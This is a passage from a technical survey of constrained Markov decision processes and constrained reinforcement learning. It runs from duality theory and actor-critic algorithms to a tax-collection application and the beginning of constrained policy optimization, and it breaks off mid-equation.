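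Beutler and Ross identified this case, in which the lowest achievable cost equals the limit, and noted that their Lagrangian method could not always solve it. This difficulty can arise only when the set of actions is infinite, because with finitely many states and actions, the dual of the linear program has a finite solution whenever the original does, even without slack.

Slack is useful in finite tables too, since it shows how large the multiplier can be. If some policy $g$ has a cost $\delta$ below the limit, the best constrained reward $R^*$ must satisfy $R^* \ge R(g) + \lambda^*\delta$, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. Therefore

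$$\lambda^* \le \frac{R^* - R(g)}{\delta}.$$

In the fast-or-slow example, "always slow" earns 4 and has a slack of 0.25, so the bound on the multiplier is $(5.5-4)/0.25 = 6$, which happens to be its exact value. An algorithm that searches for the multiplier can use such a bound as the upper limit of its search.

Slack also protects against small errors in the model. In *Stability and singular perturbations in constrained Markov decision problems*, Altman and Gaitsgory (1993) established conditions under which small changes in the costs, transition probabilities or discount factor only slightly change the optimal value and policy. If "slow" actually costs 0.001 rather than 0, the best reward under a limit of 0.25 falls by less than 0.005, but under a limit of 0 no policy is feasible.

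### Borkar's geometry and the amount of randomisation

Borkar (1988), in *A Convex Analytic Approach to Markov Decision Processes*, started from the set of all occupancy measures instead of the dynamic programming equation. He allowed a countable number of states, as in a queue with no maximum length, and kept the starting distribution fixed. For discounted problems, he proved that stationary policies can produce every occupancy measure that any policy can. He also proved that the set of these measures is convex and compact, and that its corners come from policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Compactness means that ever better policies cannot approach a value that no policy achieves. Borkar proved similar results for finite horizons, with time-dependent policies in place of stationary ones, and for runs that end when the system leaves a given set of states.

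His argument about the corners starts with a policy that randomises in some state in a way that affects where the system goes next. At a single step when the system may be in that state, replacing the randomisation with one of its two outcomes gives one new policy, and replacing it with the other gives a second. The original occupancy measure is a weighted average of the two new ones, so it lies between them and can't be a corner.

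A cost limit cuts through this set and creates new corners, as it did with the segment in the fast-or-slow example. After $M$ cuts, each corner is a mixture of at most $M+1$ of the original corners, so an operator needs at most $M+1$ lookup tables. Borkar mentions that the operator can either draw one table at random beforehand or alternate between tables over time. Piunovskiy (2005) later extended the approach to continuous time in *Discounted Continuous Time Markov Decision Processes*.

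An operator may prefer one stationary policy to a collection of tables, and several results bound how much that policy must randomise. For average rewards in finite unichain problems, *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that $K$ limits require randomisation in at most $K$ states. With a single limit, it also finds an optimal policy that alternates between actions without randomising, for example by going fast on every fourth step. Borkar's *Ergodic control of Markov chains with constraints* (1994) extends the bound on randomisation to countable state spaces under very general conditions.

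Feinberg and Shwartz (1996) proved the corresponding theorem for discounted rewards in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming*. If a problem with $M$ limits has a feasible policy, some optimal stationary policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic policy. With 1,000 states and two limits, for example, the policy may choose randomly between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state. In every other state it always takes the same action. The theorem allows countably many states and compact sets of actions, provided that transition probabilities are continuous in the action and rewards are upper semicontinuous, meaning that they never jump downwards in the limit.

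The theorem assumes that the reward and all the costs have the same discount factor. Suppose that in the fast-or-slow example the discount factor is 0.9 for the reward and 0.99 for the cost, with both sets of weights scaled to sum to 1. The best policy is now to go fast for 28 steps, go fast on the 29th with a probability of about 0.63, and go slow from then on. It earns about 9.7, because most of the reward's weight falls on early steps and most of the cost's weight falls later. The best stationary policy still earns only 5.5. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) deals with problems of this kind, which arise in production and other applications with several time scales.

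### Altman's theorems

Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) brought these results together, first for finite state spaces and then for infinite ones. Its main theorems establish when stationary policies are sufficient, when a linear program gives the answer, when the program's dual has the same value, and when finite models can approximate infinite ones.

In discounted problems, stationary policies are sufficient whatever the structure of the chain. Altman showed this for countable state and action spaces in *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations*, which also gives an equivalent linear program with countably many unknowns. In average-reward problems, stationary policies are sufficient only under further conditions on the chain, such as the unichain assumption for finite problems.

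With infinitely many states, the process may also drift off to infinity. Suppose a server earns a reward for resting, and each policy in a sequence lets the line grow longer than the last before the server returns to work. The share of time spent at any particular line length tends to zero, but no policy has an occupancy measure that is zero everywhere, so the set of occupancy measures is not compact. Altman rules this out with either of two assumptions. The first is that costs are bounded below; if they also grow without limit as the line grows, drifting off raises the average cost too much. The second is that there is a uniform Lyapunov function, a score for each state that falls on average under every policy, except in a small set of states. When the server outpaces arrivals whatever the controller does, the length of the line can serve as the score.

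The dual program combines all the dynamic programs of Beutler and Ross in one. For a discounted problem with starting distribution $\mu$, it is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{v,\;\lambda\ge 0}\quad & \sum_s \mu(s)\,v(s) + \sum_i \lambda_i d_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & v(s) \ge r(s,a) - \sum_i \lambda_i c_i(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') && \text{for every pair } (s,a).
\end{aligned}
$$

For fixed multipliers, the smallest possible $v(s)$ is the best achievable discounted total, starting from state $s$, of reward minus cost weighted by the multipliers. Minimizing over $\lambda$ then gives the lowest upper bound. In the fast-or-slow example, the optimal multiplier is again 6 for any discount factor.

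Altman proved that the dual has the same value as the constrained problem for total expected costs. These include discounted costs as a special case, because a discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as ending each run with probability 0.01 after every step. His proof covers transient MDPs, where the expected number of visits to each state is finite, and MDPs with a uniform Lyapunov function. In *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013) dropped the requirement that the process be transient or absorbing. They proved instead that, under certain technical conditions, if the linear program has an optimal solution, some stationary policy achieves it.

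The duality gap is zero because the achievable pairs of cost and reward form a convex set. This follows because cost and reward are linear in the occupancy measure, and the occupancy measures form a convex set. If each policy is plotted as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis, a multiplier corresponds to a straight line of slope $\lambda$ that touches the set of points from above. The line's height at the cost limit is the upper bound for that multiplier. Because the set is convex, some line touches it at the cost limit, and the bound from that line is the best constrained reward.

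For the fast-or-slow machine, the set is the segment from $(0,4)$ to $(1,10)$, and the line has slope 6. If only the two lookup tables are available, the set shrinks to the two endpoints, which explains the gap of 1.5. For the machine with a reward of $\sqrt{a}$, the upper edge of the set is vertical at zero cost. Increasingly steep lines bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero, so the gap is zero, but no finite slope makes the bound exactly zero. The Slater condition rules out this vertical edge.

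The same argument in symbols is an exchange of a minimum and a maximum. With $R(\nu)$ and $C(\nu)$ for the reward and cost of an occupancy measure $\nu$,

$$\max_{\nu}\,\inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\big[R(\nu)+\lambda\,(d-C(\nu))\big] \;=\; \inf_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_{\nu}\big[R(\nu)+\lambda\,(d-C(\nu))\big].$$

A measure that breaks the limit gets a value of minus infinity on the left, because $\lambda$ can grow without bound. The left side is therefore the best reward among feasible measures. The right side is the lowest of the upper bounds. A minimax theorem makes the two sides equal when the expression is continuous and linear in both $\nu$ and $\lambda$ and the set of measures is convex and compact.

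A computer can't solve a program with infinitely many unknowns, so Altman also proved that finite programs can approximate it. His *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes* (1993) studies how the problem behaves as a truncated state space or a finite horizon grows. Discounting makes the approximation fairly intuitive. If a line starts empty and grows by at most one customer per step, it can't pass 100 in the first 100 steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, all later steps together have only 0.003% of the total weight, so a model that stops at 100 customers has very little error if costs are bounded. But even a small error can make a feasible problem infeasible if there is no slack. Continuous states, such as positions and speeds, are harder to approximate. *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2018) still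 cited only two notable earlier works on that problem for discounted costs.

### Haviv's objection

Richard Bellman's principle of optimality, the basis of dynamic programming, holds that an optimal policy must remain optimal from every state it reaches. Moshe Haviv pointed out in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that a multichain problem with limits on expected frequencies can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle.

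Suppose a company has one machine, and a fair coin toss determines whether it goes permanently to site A or site B. At either site, running it slowly earns 4 at no cost. Running it fast has a cost of 1 and earns 10 at site A or 6 at site B. The expected average cost may not exceed 0.5.

The only optimal policy is to go fast all the time at A and never at B. Its expected cost is 0.5 and its expected reward is $(10+4)/2 = 7$. But once the machine arrives at A, its cost is 1 at every step, twice the limit. If it arrives at B, it never goes fast, even though the limit would allow it half the time. An operator who solves the problem again on arrival, with the same limit, would go fast half the time at either site. The expected reward would then be 7 at A and 5 at B, or 6 overall.

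Haviv's remedy applies the limit to each sample path, or single run, instead of the expectation over runs. In the example, every run must then have an average cost of at most 0.5, so the best plan is to go fast half the time at whichever site the machine reaches. This plan is still the best choice once the machine arrives, but its expected reward is 1 lower than that of the best plan under the limit on expected cost.

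Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, made a related change to discounted problems by requiring the discounted cost to stay within its limit with probability 1. The problem then becomes an ordinary MDP, and dynamic programming works again. One way to see this is to add the remaining allowance to the state. A controller with an allowance of $b$ that incurs a cost of $c$ has $(b-c)/\gamma$ left, measured from the next step, and must keep this at or above what the rest of the run requires.

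One can also defend the original model, because its optimal policy satisfies Bellman's principle if the operator keeps the multiplier on arrival instead of the limit. At a multiplier of 4, going fast is worth 6 at A and 2 at B, and going slow is worth 4, so the policy's choices of fast at A and slow at B are still the best. The limit of 0.5 applied to both sites together, and the policy gave all of it to A, where it earned more.

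Whether this is acceptable depends on what the limit protects. If a company has thousands of machines and the limit is its total fuel supply, it should clearly send the fuel to site A. If the limit is on the risk to people who live near each site, those near A have little reason to accept a doubled risk just because those near B face none. The objection does not apply to unichain problems with average rewards, where the long-run average is the same from every starting state, but it does apply to discounted problems, where the total depends on the starting state even in a unichain process.

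### The conditions behind the theorems

The classical theory rests on the following conditions, though not every theorem needs all of them:

1. All randomised policies are available, so the achievable points form a convex set.
2. The controller observes the full Markov state. If a transmitter knows only which of its messages got through, and not the condition of the channel, its best policy may depend on the whole record of successes and failures.
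3. Runs start from a fixed state or a known distribution, except in unichain problems with average rewards.
4. The Slater condition holds. It guarantees a finite multiplier when the set of actions is infinite, and in finite problems it bounds the multiplier's size.
5. The limits apply to expected costs, not to single runs, and the costs have the same discount factor as the reward.
6. The solution is exact, and the transition probabilities are known. At a multiplier of 5.99, for example, a solver with an error of 0.01 per step could return "always slow" instead of "always fast".

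## Learning without a model: stochastic approximation and actor-critic methods, 1997 to 2016

The linear programs and dynamic programs of the classical theory require the transition probabilities. For many systems nobody knows these, but an operator can run the system or a simulator and record the states, rewards and costs. From the late 1990s, researchers developed methods that learn from these records as they accumulate. In a constrained problem, these methods must find both a good policy and the right Lagrange multiplier from the same noisy data.

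### Noisy steps that shrink

Stochastic approximation, which Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced in 1951, solves equations that one can only evaluate with noise. It moves an estimate a small step after each observation and makes the steps smaller over time. A simple use is to estimate the average cost of a policy from the observed costs $c_n$:

$$U_{n+1} = U_n + \alpha_n\,(c_n - U_n).$$

Suppose the machine in the fast-or-slow example goes fast with probability 0.25 at each step. With a constant step size of 0.1, the estimate $U_n$ keeps fluctuating around 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. With a step size of $1/n$, $U_n$ is the average of all costs so far and converges to 0.25.

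The standard conditions on the step sizes are

$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition lets the steps carry the estimate any distance, so it can recover from a bad starting value. The second makes the noise die out. Steps of $1/n^2$ break the first condition, and steps of $1/\sqrt{n}$ break the second. If the estimate stays bounded, its path approaches the smooth curve that the average steps alone would trace. Convergence proofs usually study this curve, which is the solution of a differential equation, instead of the noisy path.

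### A fast critic and a slower actor

An actor-critic algorithm has a critic, which estimates how good each state is under the current policy, and an actor, which uses these estimates to change the policy. Changing the policy also changes the values that the critic should estimate. With noisy data, the critic's estimates never become exact, so the algorithm cannot hold the policy fixed until they are.

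Konda and Borkar (1999), in *Actor-Critic-Type Learning Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes*, analyse several algorithms that avoid the wait by updating both the actor and the critic at every step. They first put the actor-critic method in this form in 1997. The actor's step sizes $\beta_n$ shrink faster than the critic's step sizes $\alpha_n$, so that $\beta_n/\alpha_n \to 0$, which separates the timescales of the two updates.

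With critic step sizes $\alpha_n = n^{-0.6}$ and actor step sizes $\beta_n = n^{-0.8}$, $\alpha_n$ is about 0.00025 after a million steps, so the critic needs roughly 4,000 steps to correct most of an error. The actor's step sizes add up to only 0.06 in that time. The policy therefore hardly changes while the critic settles, so a proof can treat the policy as constant. On the actor's longer timescale, the critic's error is always close to zero, so the proof can replace the critic's estimates with the exact values for the current policy. But this separation takes a long time to develop. After 100 steps, the critic needs only about 16 steps to settle, and the actor's step sizes add up to 0.4 in that time.

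Whether the actor or the critic learns faster determines which classical method the algorithm resembles. According to *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022), a fast critic with a slow actor emulates policy iteration, which evaluates one policy fully before improving it. A fast actor with a slow critic emulates value iteration, which picks the best action in each state after every small revision of the values.

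### Borkar's constrained algorithm

Borkar (2005), in *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, extended the method to problems with cost limits. The Lagrange multiplier becomes a third quantity to learn, on the slowest timescale. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic Algorithms*, credit Borkar with the first actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs and write out a later version of the scheme in full. For a lookup table, one cost limit $d$ and an average reward to maximise, the updates after each step are

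$$
\begin{aligned}
g_n &= r_n - \lambda_n\,(c_n - d)\\
\delta_n &= g_n - L_n + v_n(s_{n+1}) - v_n(s_n)\\
L_{n+1} &= L_n + \alpha_n\,(g_n - L_n)\\
v_{n+1}(s_n) &= v_n(s_n) + \alpha_n\,\delta_n\\
U_{n+1} &= U_n + \alpha_n\,(c_n - U_n)\\
\theta_{n+1} &= \theta_n + \beta_n\,\delta_n\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_n}(a_n\mid s_n)\\
\lambda_{n+1} &= \min\{M,\ \max\{0,\ \lambda_n + \eta_n\,(U_n - d)\}\}
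\end{aligned}
$$

The first line combines reward and cost into one number, $g_n$, using the current multiplier. The second computes the temporal-difference error $\delta_n$, which is positive if the step went better than the critic's values predicted.

The next three lines are the critic. $L_n$ estimates the long-run average of $g_n$, which is the Lagrangian of the current policy. $v_n(s)$ estimates the advantage of being in state $s$. $U_n$ estimates the average cost without the reward, because the multiplier's update requires it.

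The sixth line is the actor. The parameters $\theta$ determine the action probabilities, and moving them along the gradient of $\log\pi$ makes the chosen action more likely. The actor moves $\theta$ in this direction when $\delta_n$ is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

The last line raises the multiplier when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it otherwise. It also keeps the multiplier between 0 and a large number $M$.

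In the fast-or-slow example there is only one state, so the $v$ terms cancel. Suppose the machine goes fast half the time and the multiplier is 3. Then $g_n$ is 7.75 after a fast step and 4.75 after a slow one, with an average of 6.25, so $\delta_n$ is 1.5 or −1.5 respectively. Both updates make going fast more likely. Meanwhile, the average cost of 0.5 exceeds the limit, so the multiplier rises by $0.25\,\eta_n$. Once the multiplier passes 6, the signs of $\delta_n$ reverse and the policy shifts back towards going slow.

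The multiplier's step sizes must satisfy the same two conditions as the others, and also $\eta_n/\beta_n \to 0$. With $\eta_n = 1/n$, after a million steps, the multiplier's step sizes add up to only 0.004 over the next 4,000 steps, which is how many the critic needs. The two-timescale argument now applies twice. The critic settles while the policy and the multiplier are nearly constant, and the actor approaches the best policy for a nearly constant multiplier. On the slowest timescale, $U_n$ is close to the average cost of the best policy for the current multiplier.

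### The envelope theorem and what converges

The highest value of the Lagrangian at each multiplier is $D(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$. In the fast-or-slow example, $D$ is lowest at $\lambda = 6$. To move towards the lowest point, the algorithm needs the slope of $D$, which seems difficult to find because changing the multiplier also changes the best policy.

The envelope theorem, which economists use for questions such as how a firm's profit responds to a price, removes the difficulty. If the policy is already the best one for the current multiplier, a slight change of policy has no first-order effect on the Lagrangian. Only the direct effect remains:

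$$D'(\lambda) = d - V_c(\pi_\lambda),$$

where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at $\lambda$ and $V_c$ is its average cost. Below 6 the best policy always goes fast, so the slope is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$. Above 6 it is $0.25 - 0 = 0.25$. The multiplier's update adds $\eta_n(U_n - d)$, so on average it is a step down this slope, and the algorithm never has to estimate how the policy depends on the multiplier.

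Since $D$ is convex, these steps lead the multiplier to the lowest point of $D$. The timescale argument guarantees only that the learned policy gets close to the set of policies that are optimal at the current multiplier. If only one policy is optimal at the final multiplier, the learned policy converges to it. But when the constrained optimum has to randomise, actions tie at the right multiplier, as fast and slow do when the multiplier is 6. The learned policy may then keep cycling through the tied policies, including some that break the limit, even though the multiplier has converged.

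If the multiplier stays strictly between 0 and $M$, the estimated costs meet the limit on average over the whole run, though the last iterate may not. The multiplier's total change is then the sum of all the steps $\eta_n(U_n - d)$. This sum is bounded, but the step sizes $\eta_n$ add up to infinity, so the weighted average of $U_n - d$ must tend to zero.

### Function approximation

A lookup table needs an entry for each state, which is impossible for large problems. Bhatnagar (2010), in *An Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Discounted Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the tables with parametrised functions. His algorithm handles discounted problems with several constraints. He proved that it converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy, meaning that no small change to the policy's parameters improves it.

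The actor estimates its gradient by simultaneous perturbation. This method shifts all parameters at once, each up or down at random, and runs one simulation with these shifts and another with every shift reversed. Dividing the difference in performance by twice a parameter's own shift gives an estimate for that parameter. The effects of the other parameters add noise but cancel on average, so two simulations are enough for any number of parameters. The usual method, which changes one parameter at a time, takes 200 simulations for 100 parameters.

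Bhatnagar and Lakshmanan (2012), in *An Online Actor–Critic Algorithm with Function Approximation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, addressed long-run averages. Their actor uses the temporal-difference error, as in the updates above, and the algorithm is again guaranteed to reach only a local optimum. They tested it on routing in a multi-stage queueing network with limits on the average queue lengths. They report good performance and convergence to a feasible point, which confirms that the multipliers enforced the limits but does not establish that the routing was optimal. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2015) uses similar updates of policy and multiplier to enforce limits on rare, very high costs, and also obtains locally optimal policies.

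A local optimum can be much worse than the best policy. Suppose the fast-or-slow machine also has a medium speed, which earns 3 at a cost of 0.5. The operator controls it with a single knob. The lower half of the knob's range mixes slow with medium, and the upper half mixes medium with fast. If the knob starts at slow, turning it up a little lowers the reward, so the knob stays at slow and the machine earns 4.

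If the knob starts at fast, the cost exceeds the limit and the multiplier rises. At a multiplier of 6, fast is worth 4 and medium is worth 0, so turning the knob down a little makes things worse. Fast remains a local optimum until the multiplier reaches 14, when the knob moves all the way to slow. It stays there as the multiplier falls back to 0. The machine ends up earning 4 from either start, though a lookup table could earn 5.5 by mixing slow and fast directly. If the designer had capped the multiplier at 10, the machine would have stayed at fast forever, at four times the cost limit.

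The envelope argument fails here as well. At a multiplier of 10, the best knob setting is slow, which gives $D$ a slope of 0.25. But the knob is still at fast, so the algorithm uses a slope of −0.75 and raises the multiplier further above 6.

The critic also introduces error. A linear critic computes the value of a state as a weighted sum of features, such as the length of a queue, so states with the same features get the same value. If the features do not distinguish 20 waiting messages from 200, the critic's values do not reflect the extra delay, and the actor's steps point in a slightly wrong direction. The policy then settles only near a local optimum, and how near depends on the size of this error.

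Konda and Tsitsiklis show in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* that the critic's features should ideally include the components of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The actor's gradient is the average of the action values multiplied by this vector, so it depends only on the part of the action values that lies in the span of these components. A critic that estimates action values from these features therefore omits only information that the actor could not use. An actor with 20 parameters needs 20 such features, however many states there are.

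### How fast the algorithms converge

These proofs show what happens in the limit but not how quickly the algorithms get there. Panda and Bhatnagar gave the first finite-time analysis of the average-cost algorithm with a linear critic. The algorithm needs about $\epsilon^{-2.5}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, to bring the squared length of the Lagrangian's gradient to at most $\epsilon$. Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 316 times as many samples. An earlier analysis of unconstrained actor-critic methods had found the same exponent, so the third timescale does not worsen this bound.

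A small policy gradient alone does not imply that the limit holds, however. If the fast-or-slow machine goes fast with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)(6-\lambda)$, which is nearly zero for a policy that almost always goes fast.

In *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021) study learning from a single long run in discounted problems. According to Panda and Bhatnagar, the paper's analysis covers convergence to the global optimum for lookup tables. The actor uses the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the action probabilities rather than how much it changes the parameters.

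Ganesh, Mondal and colleagues (2025) prove a convergence rate for average rewards and general parametrised policies. After $T$ steps, the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limits are both of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, so reducing either by a factor of 10 takes about 100 times as many steps. No method can improve on this order, even in problems without limits.

The result requires the learner to know the mixing time $\tau$, roughly the number of steps after which the current state hardly depends on the starting state. Without this knowledge, the rate becomes $1/T^{0.5-\epsilon}$ and applies only once $T$ is at least of order $\tau^{2/\epsilon}$. For $\tau = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is $10^{20}$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ it is $10^8$ steps, but then the error shrinks only as $T^{-0.25}$.

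### Projecting the gradient instead

Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya proposed a method in 2007 that does not need to learn a multiplier over time. The method, which they describe in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning from Intrinsic and Extrinsic Rewards* (2009), estimates a separate gradient for the reward and for each constraint. If no constraint is active, the actor follows the reward's gradient. Otherwise, it removes the part of this gradient that would change the active constraints, and adds a correction that moves the policy back towards any limit it has broken. In the fast-or-slow example, the policy's one parameter also changes the cost, so at $p = 0.25$ the method removes the whole reward gradient and the policy stays at the right mixture, apart from noise.

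Uchibe and Doya tested the method on a problem with three states, three actions and three constraints, using 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each. It satisfied the constraints early in training and found the optimal policy. A simpler method followed the reward's gradient when all constraints held and a violated constraint's gradient otherwise. It also learned to satisfy the constraints, but took longer, and it failed to maximise the reward because it seldom followed the reward's gradient. Maximising the plain sum of all the signals broke one of the constraints.

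In a second simulation, a two-jointed robot arm earned rewards for getting close to objects. With constraints on its joint angles and on contact with an unpleasant object, it learned to avoid that object after about 1,000 episodes. The method depends on good estimates of the average costs, because it uses them to determine which constraints are active. If an estimate is too low, the actor keeps following the reward's gradient even after the true average cost exceeds its limit.

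### Tax collection in New York State

*Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Abe, Melville and colleagues, 2010) describes an early large-scale application of constrained reinforcement learning, which used neither multipliers nor projected gradients. IBM built the software with New York State's tax department to decide what to do about each overdue tax debt. The department could write, phone, visit, issue a warrant, seize money through a levy, or pass the case to another office. The software had to plan ahead because a warrant may bring in no money immediately, but the law requires one before a levy.

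The constraints were of several kinds:

- Each office had a fixed number of staff hours per day, for example 225 at the call center. A phone call took 0.14 hours on average and a field visit 0.625.
- Some actions had upper limits, such as 330 transfers a day to the team for high-value cases.
- About 300 legal and business rules determined which actions were allowed for each taxpayer. One of them prohibited collection letters to invalid addresses.

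These limits had to hold at all times, because staff hours unused today are not available next month, whereas the limits in a standard CMDP apply to a total over the whole run. Abe and colleagues therefore assumed that the mix of taxpayers stays roughly the same whatever the department does, and estimated it from past data. With this estimate, they could apply the limits directly to the actions chosen at each iteration of learning.

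The system learned from about a million records, each with some 200 features of a taxpayer's situation. At each iteration, a regression divided the taxpayers into segments and estimated the long-run value $R(x,a)$ of taking action $a$ in segment $x$. A linear program then chose the number $M(x,a)$ of taxpayers in each segment who would get each action:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\max_{M\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{x,a} R(x,a)\,M(x,a)\\
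\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{x,a} C(x,a)\,M(x,a) \le B,\\
& \sum_a M(x,a) = N(x) \quad\text{for every segment } x.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $C(x,a)$ is the staff time an action takes, $B$ is the time available and $N(x)$ is the number of taxpayers in the segment. The deployed version had a staff-time limit for each office. The solution gave new estimates of future value, and the procedure repeated. The linear program replaces the maximum used in ordinary reinforcement learning, where each taxpayer would get the action with the highest value.

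Dividing $M(x,a)$ by $N(x)$ gives a randomised policy, much as in the linear programs of the 1960s. In one segment the system sent 201 cases to district offices and took no action on 1,424, so a case had a 12% chance of going to a district office. Cases in the same segment are identical in the model, but the district offices did not have time for all of them.

Abe and colleagues also compared the method with one that ignores the limits during learning and applies them only when it allocates actions. On data from a charity's mailings, with artificial limits, the constrained method earned higher rewards, and the difference was about 4% of the rewards under the charity's original policy. Evidently, estimates of an action's current value improve when they account for what the organisation will be able to do later.

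The system went live in December 2009. *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State* (Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues, 2012) reports that the department collected $83 million more in 2010 than in 2009, an increase of 8.22%. Since collections usually grew by 2 to 4% a year, the paper credits the system with $40 to $50 million of the increase. The comparison had no control group and was made by people who had built or commissioned the system. But the department issued 9% fewer warrants and 3% fewer levies in 2010 while collecting more from both, which suggests that it was choosing its cases better.

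### What the proofs require

The proofs for the three-timescale algorithms rest on four main requirements, and each has a practical drawback.

The step sizes must shrink towards zero, so a learner that has taken a million steps adapts very slowly if the system changes, for example when traffic on a network doubles.

The timescales must separate, meaning the ratio of each slower step size to the next faster one must also go to zero. A multiplier step size that is always a tenth of the actor's does not meet this requirement.

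The iterates must stay bounded, so Panda and Bhatnagar project the critic's weights onto a bounded set and cap the multiplier at $M$. The cap has to be higher than the right multiplier, which the designer does not know. For lookup tables, the designer can compute a high enough cap from the bound that the Slater condition gives, using any policy whose reward and slack are known. The machine with the knob shows that this bound may be too low for a parametrised policy.

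Finally, the learner must keep exploring, visiting every state and trying every action repeatedly. A policy that goes fast with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ always has some chance of going fast, but at $\theta = -10$ it does so only about once in 22,000 steps. In a constrained problem, the learner can also discover that an action is costly only by incurring the cost. The convergence theorems limit the policy's long-run cost, so a machine can break its limit throughout the first million steps and still satisfy them.

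## The first deep methods, 2017 and 2018: constrained policy optimization and reward constrained policy optimization

By 2016, reinforcement learning with neural networks had produced programs that played Atari games from screen pixels, controlled simulated robots and beat grandmasters at Go. These programs were free to try any behaviour that might raise the reward. An industrial robot arm can't learn to assemble a product this way if some of its trials would damage the plant or hurt people nearby.

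In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) used CMDPs for this reason. Their method, CPO, aims to keep every policy during training within the cost limits, or at least close to them.

Achiam's later thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), gives this aim as a reason to prefer limits to fixed penalties, because a penalty that leads to a safe final policy may still allow unsafe policies during training. Achiam also expects costs to carry over between tasks better than rewards do, since a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. One objection is that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. Achiam replies that programs can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards.

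### Predicting the cost of a new policy

At each update, CPO has data from the current policy $\pi$ and must predict the cost of a new policy $\pi'$. The prediction uses the cost advantage of an action,

$$A_c^\pi(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_c^\pi(s') - V_c^\pi(s),$$

where $V_c^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted cost of a run that starts in $s$. The advantage is the extra cost of taking action $a$ once and then going back to $\pi$.

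Now add up the discounted advantages along a run of the new policy. The value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. Only the costs of the run and the value of its first state remain. Taking expectations gives the performance-difference identity:

$$V_c(\pi') - V_c(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_c^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

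Here $\rho_{\pi'}(s)$ is the discounted share of time the new policy spends in state $s$, which is its occupancy measure summed over actions. The same identity holds for the reward.

In the fast-or-slow example, if the machine goes fast with probability $p$, the cost advantage is $1-p$ for going fast and $-p$ for going slow. A new policy that goes fast with probability $p'$ has an average cost advantage of $p'-p$. With a discount factor of 0.99, the identity correctly gives a rise in total cost of $100(p'-p)$.

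With more than one state, the learner has to run the new policy to find $\rho_{\pi'}$. CPO instead uses $\rho_\pi$, which it can estimate from its data. Suppose that under the old policy, a robot sometimes steps onto a ledge but always steps back at once, at no cost. Under a new policy, it steps onto the ledge more often and lingers there, risking a fall. If the robot spends ten times as much time on the ledge as before, CPO's estimate of the extra cost is only a tenth of the true figure.

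Achiam and colleagues bound this error. Let $D_{TV}(s)$ be half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities in state $s$, so that it is 0.05 if the probability of going fast rises from 0.25 to 0.30. They prove that

$$\sum_s\big|\rho_{\pi'}(s)-\rho_\pi(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi}\big[D_{TV}(s)\big].$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because one different choice can change which states the system visits for the rest of the run. Combining this bound with the identity gives

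$$V_c(\pi') - V_c(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_\pi,\,a\sim\pi'}\Big[A_c^\pi(s,a) + \frac{2\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,D_{TV}(s)\Big],$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage.

Earlier bounds of this kind used the largest change in any state. The new bound uses the average change over the states the current policy visits, which a program can estimate from samples.

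### The trust-region update

An algorithm could require the upper bound on the new policy's cost, rather than the estimate, to stay within the limit. If it also applied a similar penalty to the reward estimate and started from a feasible policy, every update would give a feasible policy with at least as much reward as before. But for discount factors near 1, the safety margin in the bound is so large that the policy would hardly change.

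CPO therefore drops the margin and limits the size of the step, following trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 method for problems without cost limits. Its update is

$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_\theta}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\
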